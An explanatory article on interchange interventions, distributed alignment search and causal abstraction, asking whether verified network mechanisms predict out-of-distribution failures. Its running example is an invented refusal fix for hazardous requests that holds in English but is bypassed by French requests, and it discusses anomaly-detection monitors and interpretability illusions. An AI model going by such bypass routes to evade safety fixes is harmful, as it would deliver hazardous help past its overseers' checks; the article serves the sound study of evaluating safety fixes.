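# Interchange interventions and verified causal abstractions as predictors of out-of-distribution failure

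## How a network is tested against a high-level causal model

In an interchange intervention, a researcher runs an artificial neural network on one input, replaces part of its internal state with the values that part took on another input, and checks whether the output changes the way a simple explanation of the network implies. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their answers. Researchers mostly use it to test explanations, but some now also use it for prediction, because an explanation that passes the test might show which inputs the network will get wrong.

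The question becomes practical when someone tries to correct a model. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) studied one such fix, an instruction telling a language model to pretend that it knew no people or places from the Harry Potter books. They then gave the model a passage and asked which book it came from. The model followed the instruction in 97% of cases with the original wording and in 92% with a reworded request. Suppose a team has a fix that passed every test they ran, and they have also found the part of the network that carries the decision to refuse and confirmed its role by experiment. Before release, someone still has to say where the fix will stop working. More testing helps up to a point, but nobody can try every wording of every request, so it matters whether the confirmed mechanism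 helps predict if the fix will work on the untried ones.

### Reading a network as a causal model

A causal model is a list of variables, each with a rule that sets its value from the values of others. A neural network already has this form. Its variables are its activations, the numbers it computes layer by layer between input and output, and its rules are the arithmetic fixed by its weights. Researchers intervene on a network by overwriting some of its activations and recomputing everything downstream. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers can measure and set every variable in a network exactly, which they cannot do with weather, brains or economies. The difficulty is that a complete list of activations and weights accounts for every output but gives a human reader no understanding.

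A high-level causal model is a small set of named variables and rules that a researcher proposes as a description of how the network gets its output on one task. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) call the network itself the low-level causal model in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. The low-level model's variables are the individual dimensions of the network's hidden vectors. Comparing the two models requires an alignment map, a function that translates the network's activations into values of the high-level variables. Anything the high-level model treats as irrelevant to the output is called a background variable.

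The high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network when two routes always lead to the same place. One can intervene on the network and translate the result, or translate first and make the matching intervention on the high-level model. In symbols, with $L$ for the network, $H$ for the high-level model, $\tau$ for the translation, $x$ for an input and $I$ for an intervention,

$$\tau(L_I(x)) = H_{\tau(I)}(\tau(x)).$$

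The equation has to hold for every input and every intervention that has a high-level counterpart, which is a lot to ask.

### A swap worked by hand

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard illustration. A network takes three digits a, b and c and always outputs their correct sum. One hypothesis is that it first computes S = a + b, keeping c separate, and then adds c to S. The network's perfect accuracy doesn't help test this hypothesis, because a network that computed b + c first would be just as accurate.

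Suppose the base input is (1, 2, 3), which gives 6, and the source input is (4, 5, 6), which gives 15. In the high-level model, S is 4 + 5 = 9 on the source, so copying S from the source into the base run gives 9 + 3 = 12. The researcher guesses which of the network's activations hold S, records their values while the network processes (4, 5, 6), and writes those values into the same activations while it processes (1, 2, 3). An output of 12 supports the guess. If the output stays at 6, changing those activations has no effect on the answer for these inputs. An output of 15 suggests that they carry the sum of all three numbers.

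One agreeing pair is weak evidence, and this one is especially weak because each source digit is exactly 3 more than the base digit in the same position. Copying b + c would therefore also give 12 (1 + 11), as would copying a + c (2 + 10). A Stanford AI Lab walk-through of the same example uses the same source but has (1, 3, 5) as its base. With that base, copying a + b gives 14, copying b + c gives 12 and copying a + c gives 13, so a single swap can distinguish all three hypotheses. Successful swaps support one hypothesis over its rivals only if the hypotheses predict different outputs for the pairs tested.

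The name and the first large experiment date from 2020. In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) made about 7 million swaps at one location in the language model BERT and described their method as "not yet formally grounded". The 2021 paper grounded it by connecting the swaps to an existing theory of causal abstraction. It also set out the procedure that later work follows, which is to formulate a high-level model, search for an alignment, and verify the alignment by interchange interventions. The 2025 journal article states the theory in general form and uses the same definitions to describe many other interpretability techniques.

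### Interchange intervention accuracy

A single failed swap rules out an exact match, and in networks trained on complicated tasks some swaps nearly always fail. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) therefore defines interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of base and source pairs on which the intervened network gives the same output as the high-level model under the matching intervention.

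In their example, a network receives two truth values, p and q, coded 1 for true and 0 for false, and should answer "true" only if both are true. It has two hidden neurons, H₁ = 0.45p + 0.05q and H₂ = 0.05p + 0.5q, and it answers "true" when H₁ + H₂ exceeds 1. It answers correctly for all four possible inputs. The hypothesis is that H₁ plays the role of p and H₂ the role of q. The table gives the value of H₁ + H₂ after copying H₁ from the source run into the base run (T for true, F for false, p written first).

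| Base input | Source T,T | Source T,F | Source F,T | Source F,F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T,T | 1.05 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| F,T | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| T,F | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| F,F | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

The high-level model gives "true" when p is true in the source and q is true in the base, which happens in the four cells at the top left. Only one of those values, 1.05, exceeds 1, so the network gives "false" in the other three. Both models give "false" in the remaining twelve cells, so they agree on 13 of 16 pairs. Copying H₂ instead produces three more failures, so the models agree on 26 of 32 interventions in total, an IIA of 81.25%.

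The score of 81.25% is much less impressive than it sounds, because a broken network that always answered "false" would agree on the same twelve cells and score 75%. An IIA is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what a trivial network would score. The table also shows how swaps go beyond ordinary testing. When base and source are the same input, Geiger and colleagues note, IIA is just ordinary accuracy. The network passes in all four of the sixteen cells where this is the case. It fails only in mixed states that no normal input produces, such as H₁ from (T,F) together with H₂ from (F,T).

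With four inputs, researchers can test every pair. The three-digit adding task has 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs, and ordinary language has no useful upper limit, so researchers estimate IIA on a random sample. A reported score of 98% is therefore an estimate for the pairs they sampled from. IIA also compares only final outputs, so even a score of 100% does not quite establish a causal abstraction, as a researcher who writes on the Alignment Forum as Erik points out.

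### Distributed alignment search

The researcher has so far had to guess where a variable sits, assuming that it has neurons of its own, but often it doesn't. Suppose the adding network has a hidden layer of two neurons and stores S along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and c along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6). On the base (1, 2, 3), S and c are both 3 and the neurons hold (−0.6, 4.2). On the source (4, 5, 6), S is 9, c is 6, and the neurons hold (0.6, 10.8). The output unit adds −0.2 times the first neuron to 1.4 times the second, which gives the correct sums, 6 and 15. Replacing the base's S with the source's should give 9 + 3 = 12, but copying the first neuron alone gives 5.76, and copying the second alone gives 15.24. Someone who tried neurons one at a time would wrongly conclude that this network has no variable S.

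Distributed alignment search, or DAS, looks for directions instead of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced it. The idea is to rotate the activations into a new set of axes, swap along some of those axes, and rotate back. In the notation of Huang and colleagues, with light relabelling, the new activations are

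$$r_{new} = (I - Q^\top Q)\, r_{base} + Q^\top Q\, r_{source}.$$

Here $r_{base}$ and $r_{source}$ are the activations at the chosen place in the two runs, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The rows of $Q$ are perpendicular directions of length 1, so multiplying a vector by $Q^\top Q$ keeps only the part that lies along those directions. The formula thus takes the variable from the source run and everything else, the background, from the base run.

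In the two-neuron network, $Q$ has the single row (0.6, 0.8). The source contributes 9 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5.4, 7.2). Removing the base's component along that direction leaves (−2.4, 1.8). The two vectors sum to (3.0, 9.0), from which the output unit computes −0.6 + 12.6 = 12, the same output as the high-level model.

Nobody knows $Q$ in advance for a real network, so DAS learns it:

1. The researcher picks a layer, a position in the text and a number of directions, and starts from some initial $Q$.
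2. The researcher draws base and source pairs and works out from the high-level model what the output should be after each swap. This is the counterfactual label.
3. The network processes each base input with $r_{new}$ in place of its own activations.
4. Gradient descent, which adjusts numbers by small steps in whatever direction reduces an error, changes $Q$ so that the network gives the counterfactual label more probability. The last two steps repeat until training ends.

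The error to reduce is the cross-entropy, averaged over the pairs:

$$\ell_Q = \mathbb{E}_i\left[-\,y_{cf,i} \cdot \log y_{new,i}\right],$$

where $y_{new,i}$ is the network's output distribution after the swap and $y_{cf,i}$ marks the counterfactual label with a 1 and every other answer with a 0. For a one-token answer this comes down to minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the expected answer. A probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 costs about 2.3.

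Training changes only $Q$, while the network's weights and the high-level model stay fixed. The researcher makes other choices outside the training loop. Huang and colleagues, for example, searched over several layers and text positions, and over numbers of directions in powers of two. They trained on 10,000 pairs, about 1% of those available among 1,024 inputs, and used only inputs that the network had answered correctly. An alignment found this way describes how the network produces correct answers on inputs like those used in the search.

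DAS can perform much better than a search over neurons. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to look at two pairs of objects and answer "true" if both pairs matched or neither did. The natural high-level model computes whether the left pair matches, whether the right pair matches, and whether those two answers agree. A brute-force search over groups of neurons reached at most 60% IIA for this model, while DAS reached 100% on the pairs it trained on. Without the rotation, they might reasonably have rejected a correct explanation. But a passed test should be interpreted with caution because DAS is optimized to make the swaps succeed. Any conclusion about other inputs needs a separate argument.

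### Inputs that differ from the tested ones

"Out-of-distribution" usually means unlike the training data, but this definition is hard to apply to a large language model. Outsiders often have no access to the training data, and Huang and colleagues add that even someone who has it does not know which features the model uses, and so cannot tell which differences matter. They instead define a shift relative to the task's mechanism. A shifted input changes something the correct rule ignores, or gives the rule's variables unusual values, while the rule itself stays the same.

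One task asks whether an item costs between a lower and an upper price. The rule compares three numbers, so the currency symbol and the spelling of the question are background. Changing the symbol lowered accuracy from 96% to 91%, and adding typing errors and abbreviations lowered it to 80%, although the comparison stayed the same. Another task is to pick out the name that a sentence does not repeat. Its altered version replaces common American names with the names of Chinese poets, written in Chinese, which changes the values of the variables but keeps the rule.

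Under this definition, every shifted input still has a right answer, so one can count errors. But a misspelt question counts as shifted even if it is common in the training data. The definition also excludes inputs for which the rule itself is in doubt, such as a question about an actor's career when the model is under the Harry Potter instruction and the actor appeared in the films. People who deploy fixes constantly run into such cases. The researchers also deliberately kept perturbations that noticeably lowered accuracy. They had already found the weak spots by testing inputs, so the analysis of the model's internals only had to pick out the individual errors, which is easier than finding a weak spot that nobody has tried yet.

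### Scoring a predictor of errors

A method that predicts errors usually gives each answer a score, which is higher when the answer is more likely to be correct. AUC-ROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well these scores rank the answers. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

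Suppose three correct answers receive scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong answers receive 0.6 and 0.3. Of the six pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, the correct answer ranks higher in all but one (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC-ROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUC-ROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a method whose scores are all far too high can still have an AUC-ROC of 1.

For the same reason, the AUC-ROC figure does not show how many false alarms a user will face. Huang and colleagues evaluate on sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, whereas the price task in its original form had about 4 wrong answers in 100. Among 1,000 answers with 40 errors, a predictor that catches 90% of errors and flags 10% of correct answers, which most people would call good, flags 36 errors and 96 correct answers, so nearly three in four flags are mistaken. Whether that is tolerable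 depends on the consequences of each flag, which AUC-ROC does not measure.

### Three things that "predicts failure" can mean

People who say that a verified mechanism predicts failure may have quite different claims in mind.

The most modest claim concerns a single input. After the network has processed it, the method predicts whether the answer is likely to be wrong. One way Huang and colleagues do this is counterfactual simulation, which copies the causal variable from the new input into inputs with verified answers and checks the outputs. Erik describes a related use called mechanistic anomaly detection, which learns an explanation of the model on normal inputs and then checks whether that explanation still holds on a new one. AUC-ROC is a sensible measure for predictions of this type. Such predictions suit a monitor that runs alongside a deployed model, but they don't describe future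 failures for the person who must sign off on a fix.

To predict failure on new inputs, it helps to have a region, which is a description, written in advance, of the inputs on which the mechanism holds. In an early example from 2020, Geiger, Richardson and Potts compared BERT with a short program that looks up how two words are related and reverses the answer if the sentence contains "not". The two did not match across the whole dataset, but they did on several groups of examples. The largest group had 98 examples and drew on only 13 of the dataset's 69 more specific words, so it had some coherence of meaning. This copy of BERT had already been trained further on negated sentences, and it answered well far beyond those groups. A network can therefore give correct answers outside the region where an explanation holds, by using some other mechanism.

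The most ambitious claim is a prediction of the rule that a whole model will follow when its inputs change. Before that further training, the models had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another using a general collection of sentence pairs. Being in a taxi implies being in a car, but negation reverses the direction, so not being in a car implies not being in a taxi. BERT did very well on pairs without negation, but its accuracy on pairs with "not" was almost zero. Guessing would have scored near 50%, so BERT was following a definite rule that ignored "not". Its training collection had only 38 examples with negation in both sentences, which gave it little reason to do otherwise. Predicting the rule would have meant saying, before anyone ran the negated pairs, that BERT's answers would be reversed. Each model provides only one test of such a prediction, however many inputs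 are run through it, so checking whether a method can make these predictions requires a large number of trained models.

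## What a passed test proves about untested inputs

The equation that defines causal abstraction has to hold for every input, which in practice means every input in a set the researcher chose. That set also determines which interventions the test includes. Interchange interventions can only write in values that the network reaches on some actual input, as Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) point out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. A larger set of inputs therefore adds new values to copy and new runs to copy them into. A high-level model that is an exact causal abstraction of a network on one set of inputs can still describe the network badly on a larger set.

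### A fix that works only in English

Suppose a team has fine-tuned a network to refuse hazardous requests. Their high-level model has one variable, V, which is 1 if the request is hazardous and 0 if it is harmless, and the rule is to refuse when V is 1. Inside the network, a single neuron determines whether it refuses. The neuron outputs 1 when the request is hazardous and written in English, and 0 otherwise.

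The team aligns V with this neuron and tests only English requests. On those requests the neuron always equals V, so every swap succeeds. Copying the neuron's value from a hazardous request makes the network refuse, and copying it from a harmless one makes the network answer. Even if the team tested every pair of English requests, the IIA would still be 100%, and the network would still answer a hazardous request in French.

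Adding French to the test gives four kinds of input (hazardous or harmless, English or French) and 16 kinds of pair. The network fails on the four kinds of pair whose source is a hazardous French request, so its IIA is 75% if all kinds are equally common. But it passes whenever the source is English, even if the base is French, because the copied neuron triggers a refusal in any language. A team that translated only its base inputs would get a perfect score and might well conclude that the fix works in French.

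### Where a failure on a new input can come from

The team learns something from the swaps that it would not learn from checking answers. Let $O(v, b)$ be the network's output when the variable V has value $v$ and the background variables have values $b$, and let $g(v)$ be the high-level model's output. If every swap among the tested inputs succeeds, then $O(v, b) = g(v)$ for every combination of a tested value and a tested background, so on these combinations the output depends on the input only through V. A hundred inputs, some hazardous and some harmless, yield 200 such combinations (two values of V and a hundred backgrounds), and half of them never occurred in an ordinary run during the test.

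If the network then gets a new input wrong, there are three possible causes. It may have set V incorrectly. It may have set V correctly, but the rest of the network didn't use V in this context. Or the rest of the network did use the correct V, but something in the background overrode it. These cover every case because V and the background together make up the network's whole state at that point. The argument doesn't show how likely each cause is, and a passed test on English requests rules out none of them for French.

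Swaps can help locate the fault. Each invented network in the table passes every English test but answers a hazardous request in French. The last two columns show the results of swaps that should make the network refuse.

| Fault | V copied from a hazardous French request into a harmless English one | V copied from a hazardous English request into a harmless French one |
|---|---|---|
| V set wrongly: the detector responds only to English | answers | refuses |
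| V not read: the refusal step checks V only in English text | refuses | answers |
| Background interferes: V adds 1 to a refusal score, French text subtracts 2, and the network refuses above 0.5 | refuses | answers |

The swaps separate the first network from the other two, which give identical results. To tell the second and third apart, we have to look at the refusal score. With a French base, changing V from 0 to 1 raises the score by 1 in the third network but doesn't change it in the second. Setting V to 3 would repair the third network by making it refuse in French, but no value of V would repair the second.

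This is the best reason to expect a verified mechanism to help with prediction. A team can look for wordings that change V, or that put the network in a state unlike the tested ones, instead of trying every wording. For example, it could translate one request into fifty languages and check whether V stays the same, without reading the answers. That check would catch the first fault in the table but miss the other two.

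Two gaps remain. Activations are real numbers, so a new input almost never has exactly the same background as a tested one. Extending the result to the new input therefore requires assuming that similar backgrounds have similar effects. A swap can also succeed through a pathway the network does not normally use, in which case the "V" the team verified plays no part in ordinary runs.

### What 1,000 successful swaps establish

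Researchers rarely test every pair, even within their chosen set. Suppose they draw 1,000 pairs at random from that set and see no failures. If the true failure rate were $p$, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^{1000}$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.3%, so they can be 95% confident that the failure rate in the set is below about 0.3%.

According to *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026), such a guarantee requires the evaluator to declare a distribution of inputs and a distribution of interventions, draw independently from both, and use a score with fixed limits, such as 0 for agreement and 1 for disagreement. Changing the distribution of interventions changes the claim. If a high-level model has many variables, a test that swaps each with probability 0.1 leaves most of the base run intact. A test that uses a probability of 0.5 is much harsher, and a good result on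 the milder test does not guarantee a good result on this one.

The evaluator also has to fix the number of tests in advance. People often stop testing when the results look good, which invalidates an ordinary confidence interval. Asiaee therefore offers confidence sequences, which are intervals that stay valid however often someone checks the results. By Asiaee's formulas, the simplest form gives an upper limit of about 9.5% on the failure rate after 1,000 clean pairs, against 4.3% for the corresponding interval with a fixed sample. Both limits are looser than 0.3% because they work for any bounded score, not only for pass and fail. A sharper version, which accounts for how much the scores vary, needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in Asiaee's experiments.

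Evaluators may also want to focus on the kinds of intervention that have already failed. A plain average would then overstate the failure rate, so Asiaee reweights the results so that an intervention drawn at twice its normal rate counts half as much. Some draws always come from the original distribution, which limits how heavily any one result can count. When Asiaee applied the methods to image classifiers and to a proposed circuit in the language model GPT-2 Small, some high scores held up, but some apparent differences between methods had no statistical support.

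Pairs in an interchange test are not independent if they share inputs. A researcher can form 1,024 ordered pairs from only 32 independent inputs. If a fault affects 5% of inputs, there is a 19% chance that none of the 32 has it, in which case all 1,024 pairs might succeed. Drawing a fresh base and source for each of 1,000 pairs takes 2,000 inputs, and it is practically impossible that none of those would have the fault.

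A bound on failed swaps also doesn't bound wrong answers. An ordinary run corresponds to a swap whose base and source are the same input. With 10,000 inputs, there are 100 million ordered pairs, and only 0.01% of them pair an input with itself. Every ordinary run could therefore fail while the failure rate over all pairs stayed far below 0.3%. Nobody expects this of a real network, but it is a reason to report plain accuracy next to IIA.

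The larger limitation is that the guarantee applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test pairs. Suppose that, for the network whose detector responds only to English, a hazardous French request is the source in 0.2% of pairs. A sample of 1,000 pairs will contain none of these requests about one time in seven. The bound of 0.3% is correct here, but the network will still answer every hazardous request that a user makes in French.

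When the mix of inputs changes, the failure rate can rise at most tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, if no kind of pair becomes more than ten times as common as it was in the sample. This limit is useful for gradual changes in who uses a model, but less useful for safety fixes, because people who want hazardous answers will search for requests that work and share them. If the original distribution contained no French requests, their increase can't be expressed as a multiple, so the sample provides no limit on failures in French.

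### Guarantees for a limited amount of shift

One response is to build distribution shift into the definition of an abstraction. In *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026) distinguish abstractions by the environments in which they have to hold, where an environment is a probability distribution over whatever enters a model from outside. An exact abstraction has to hold in one fixed environment, and a uniform abstraction in all of them. Someone checking a fix would want a uniform abstraction, but learning one from data would require samples from infinitely many environments. Felekis and colleagues instead propose an abstraction that holds across a limited set of relevant environments.

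Their method starts from data collected in a single environment and draws a boundary around it. It then looks for the translation $\tau$ whose worst error inside that boundary is as small as possible:

$$\min_{\tau}\ \max_{\rho \in B_\varepsilon(\hat\rho)}\ \mathbb{E}_{\iota}\left[e_\tau(\rho, \iota)\right].$$

Here $\hat\rho$ is the environment estimated from the data, $B_\varepsilon(\hat\rho)$ contains every environment within distance $\varepsilon$ of it, and $\iota$ is an intervention. The error $e_\tau$ measures how much the results of the two routes in the definition of causal abstraction differ.

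The distance is the 2-Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. If every input moves by 1 unit, the distance is at most 1. If only 1% of the inputs move, but by 10 units each, the distance is also at most 1, since $\sqrt{0.01 \times 10^2} = 1$. A boundary of radius 1 thus allows either a small change to every input or a large change to a few.

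The guarantee requires that neither model has causal cycles and that each variable is a function of its causes plus an independent noise term. The translation must also be linear, and the researcher must supply the map between low-level and high-level interventions. Under these conditions, Felekis and colleagues derive limits on the worst-case error and a principled way to choose the radius. They also report that their abstractions are more robust than those from existing methods to shifted environments and to errors in the assumed causal structure or intervention map.

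Language models fit this framework poorly. As Asiaee notes, a trained network is deterministic once its input is fixed, so its variables have no separate noise terms, and the only randomness is in which input arrives. One could treat the mix of requests as the environment, but this would require a distance between requests that counts a French translation as close to the English original. It would also require choosing a radius large enough to include French before knowing that French was the problem. The approach improves on an unstated assumption about future inputs by making it explicit, but the assumption can still be wrong.

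### With a free choice of alignment map, every correct model fits

So far the alignment map has been fixed and the inputs have been in doubt. But researchers choose the map to make swaps succeed. DAS lets them choose only rotations, while *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) considers any reversible function. It proves that, with this freedom and under five assumptions, any high-level model that gives the right answers on a task is a causal abstraction of any network, with interventions limited to values that actual inputs produce. This includes high-level models that reach those answers in completely different ways.

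The assumptions are these:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text and for digital images.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activations that would make the network produce it.
- The network is wide and deep enough to give every high-level variable a place of its own in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
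- The network solves the task.

Most of the conditions are mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the standard architecture of language models, satisfy the second almost surely when their weights are random real numbers. The third can fail because a language model's last step may prevent some words from ever being its top prediction, though Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this seldom matters in practice.

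The network that adds three digits illustrates the idea of the proof. Each input gets a code of two identical numbers formed from its digits, so (1, 3, 5) becomes (0.135, 0.135). A map from activations to codes exists because no two inputs share activations. Each number identifies the whole input, so the first one determines a + b, and the researcher can declare that it represents the variable S = a + b.

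Copying the first number from the source (4, 5, 6) into the base (1, 3, 5) gives the mixed code (0.456, 0.135). No ordinary input has this code, so the researcher can choose which activations it stands for. The high-level model adds S = 9 from the source to c = 5 from the base and outputs 14. The researcher therefore picks unused activations that make the network output 14, then does the same for every other mixed code. With 1,000 inputs there are 999,000 mixed codes, and suitable activations exist for all of them, so every swap succeeds.

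Suppose a rival researcher holds that the network computes b + c first. The same mixed code should now give 11 + 1 = 12, so the rival picks activations that output 12, and again every swap succeeds. Both researchers used the same network and the same two inputs, so the arithmetic that distinguishes their hypotheses is all in the map, which works as a very large lookup table. The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer, which is possible because countably many codes can't use up the uncountably many available activations.

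The theorem proves that such a map exists. Sutter and colleagues compare it to "extreme overfitting" because building it takes perfect knowledge of the network and of every input, and they do not claim that anyone could learn it from limited data. The theorem also covers only networks that answer every input in the set correctly, so it has no direct implications for wrong answers. But if a perfect map exists for every correct high-level model, finding a map for one of them doesn't justify the common inference that the network follows that model.

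### Random networks and unseen names

Sutter and colleagues tested whether flexible maps can be learned in practice. They used a reversible neural network as their most flexible map and compared it with linear maps of the kind DAS uses. They began with the task from the original DAS paper, in which a small network compares two pairs of objects. With linear maps, IIA dropped sharply in the network's third layer, but with the flexible map it was close to perfect in every layer. They then tried untrained networks with random weights. In the best of five runs, the flexible map reached an IIA of over 80%, where guessing would give about 50%.

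For one correct high-level model, whose only internal variable is a copy of the first object, IIA stayed around 50% with every map, even though the theorem implies that a perfect map exists. When the researchers trained the flexible map on only 1,000 swaps, it fitted more than 99% of them. When they trained it on 1.28 million, it never fitted more than 55% of them. They concluded that the map was probably too small to hold such a complicated table. The limited size of a real map therefore gives some protection, but nobody knows in advance how much.

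Sutter and colleagues also tested four language models from the Pythia family, with 31 to 410 million parameters. The task is to complete a sentence such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is the name that has not been repeated. The high-level model has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Before training, when the weights were random, the flexible map achieved an IIA of 100% at every model size. After training, only the two larger models could do the task, but the flexible map also aligned the high-level model with the two smaller ones, though less accurately.

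The theorem doesn't cover these random networks, because they don't solve the task. The problem therefore occurs in practice even where the proof doesn't apply. The findings also matter for predicting failure, because a high IIA in a network that gets ordinary sentences wrong is no sign that it will get others right.

The researchers' choice of data split affected the results. In the main experiments, the training and test sets shared names but no sentences. In an appendix, they repeated the test on the largest model with entirely different names in the two sets. The flexible map now failed on the random network. On the trained network it still achieved perfect IIA, and a linear map did reasonably well. The paper's main discussion mentions only the failure, as evidence that the learned map does not generalise, and omits the map's success on the trained network.

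The exception is the more useful part of the result. Changing the names changes the background but not the variable, which is their order. A map that had memorised particular names failed on new ones, while a map fitted to a network that can do the task still worked. Researchers who want to use a mechanism for prediction should therefore test the alignment on inputs that differ from those used to find it, in a way that resembles the shift they are worried about. However, this is one experiment on one model and one layer, and new names are a small change compared with a new language.

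### Restricting the map

Researchers can also limit the maps they allow. In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues used a task with three pairs of objects, where the answer is "true" if the middle pair and at least one of the outer pairs match. A network can compute this in two ways that give the same answer on every input. It can check whether the left and middle pairs both match, check whether the middle and right pairs both match, and answer "true" if either check succeeds. Or it can check the middle pair only once, and answer "true" if that pair matches and either outer pair does.

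The researchers trained one network to use the first method and another to use the second, so they knew the right explanation for each. In the second layer, where they had trained each network to store its variables, linear maps gave a perfect IIA for the method the network had learned and only about 75% or 65% for the other. With the flexible map, the difference almost disappeared. In this case the test was informative because the maps were restricted to linear ones.

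The Pythia results support the same conclusion. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the name task around training step 3,000. The most flexible map had near-perfect IIA throughout, even before training, whereas the linear map's IIA rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy. Sutter and colleagues have an intuition that this favours linear maps but say they can't justify it formally. The linear map's IIA was also sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so some of that IIA may have come from the map rather than the model.

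Linear maps have a drawback too, because networks don't store everything linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite work in which language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. A researcher may therefore reject a correct explanation by allowing only linear maps, or accept a wrong one by allowing more flexible maps. They advise choosing case by case, depending on whether there is reason to think the variable is stored linearly.

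Linear maps are not always safe either. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows, in theory and by experiment, that some linear maps can combine causally unrelated features to imitate the variable the researcher was looking for. In one of its tasks, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Pure rotations are more restricted, but they failed to recover meaningful representations in tasks that needed more flexibility. *Parasite Features* recommends using flexible maps where simple ones fail, together with rigorous checks for spurious pathways.

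Philosophers faced the same problem long before neural networks became popular. Under an early proposal, a physical system performs a computation if some mapping takes its states to the computation's states. Critics replied that, with enough freedom in the mapping, far too many systems would qualify, and many philosophers concluded that the criteria had to be stricter. Geiger and colleagues describe this history in their paper on computational explanation and argue that the choice of mappings is best studied in connection with generalisation and prediction. That seems right here. A restriction on the mapping is worth imposing if the explanations that satisfy it make better predictions on new inputs.

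### Several explanations for one network

Even a simple, reversible change of description can alter which variables appear to matter. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with two small circuits for the task with two pairs of objects. Both circuits compute whether the left pair matches. The first also computes whether the right pair matches, then compares the two results. The second computes the final answer separately from all four objects and copies it to the output.

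In the second circuit, overwriting "left pair matches" has no effect on the output. But a researcher can define a new variable that is 1 whenever "left pair matches" and the final answer have the same value. This variable records whether the right pair matches, and using it makes the second circuit an exact translation of the first. In the translated version, overwriting "left pair matches" does change the output, because holding the new variable fixed requires changing the stored answer too. Whether "left pair matches" causes the output therefore depends on which descriptions the researcher accepts. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) concludes more generally that exact agreement under interventions does not settle where in a network a high-level variable is represented.

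Trained networks also have this problem. Sutter and colleagues cite *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025), which showed that several high-level models can align with the same network, and that one high-level model can align with different parts of it.

This matters for prediction when the explanations imply different behavior on new inputs. "Refuse if the request is hazardous" and "refuse if the request is hazardous and in English" both fit the invented network perfectly on English requests, but they make opposite predictions about hazardous requests in French, so choosing between them requires testing one.

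Two explanations can predict the same answer on every input the network gets right and still predict different errors. In the task with three pairs, the right answer is "true" when all three match. Suppose something unusual about such an input makes the network wrongly set one internal variable to "false". If the network checks "left and middle" and "middle and right" separately, and the mistake affects the first check, the second still holds and the answer is still "true". If the network checks the middle pair only once and the mistake affects that check, the answer is wrong. Predicting whether this input will fail therefore requires knowing which method the network uses. In Sutter and colleagues' experiment, the linear maps could be used to identify the method, but the flexible maps could not.

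## Interventions that succeed through pathways the network does not normally use

A swap can produce the output that a high-level model predicts while acting on the wrong part of the network. The theorem on unrestricted alignment maps needed arbitrary functions for this, but a rotation of the kind DAS learns is enough. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls the result an interpretability illusion, because it seems to show how the network works but is an effect of the intervention.

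### A perfect score from the wrong units

The paper's smallest example is a network that takes a number x and outputs x. If we relabel its units, the hidden state is (x, 0, x) and the output is h₁ + 2h₂.

- h₁ carries x to the output.
- h₂ would change the output if it moved, but it is 0 on every input. Makelov and colleagues call such a direction dormant.
- h₃ also equals x, but the output ignores it, so they call it causally disconnected.

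We now swap the component along the direction (0, 1, 1) from a source with x = 5 into a base with x = 1. Scaled to length 1, the direction is (0, 1, 1)/√2. The source state (5, 0, 5) has a component of 5/√2 along it, and the base state (1, 0, 1) has a component of 1/√2. The swap adds the difference of 4/√2 along that direction, which changes the base state by (0, 2, 2). The new state is (1, 2, 3) and the output is 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, as the high-level model predicts.

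The same happens for every pair of inputs, so the IIA is 100%. Yet the swap leaves h₁ unchanged, even though h₁ is the only unit that carries x to the output in ordinary runs. The direction carries information about x through h₃ and affects the output through h₂, and the swap connects the two.

The DAS objective doesn't penalize interventions that work through pathways the network doesn't normally use. In this network, a direction (a, b, c) of length 1 gives a perfect score whenever (a + c)(a + 2b) = 1. Infinitely many directions satisfy that equation, and a method that uses only outputs can't identify which one the network uses.

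The choice matters on shifted inputs. Suppose h₃ drops to 0 on them, so that the state is (x, 0, 0). The network still answers correctly, because it never used h₃. But neither the source nor the base now has any component along (0, 1, 1), so the swap does nothing and the output stays at 1 instead of changing to 5. Someone who used the verified direction to warn of failures would see the IIA collapse and wrongly expect the network to fail.

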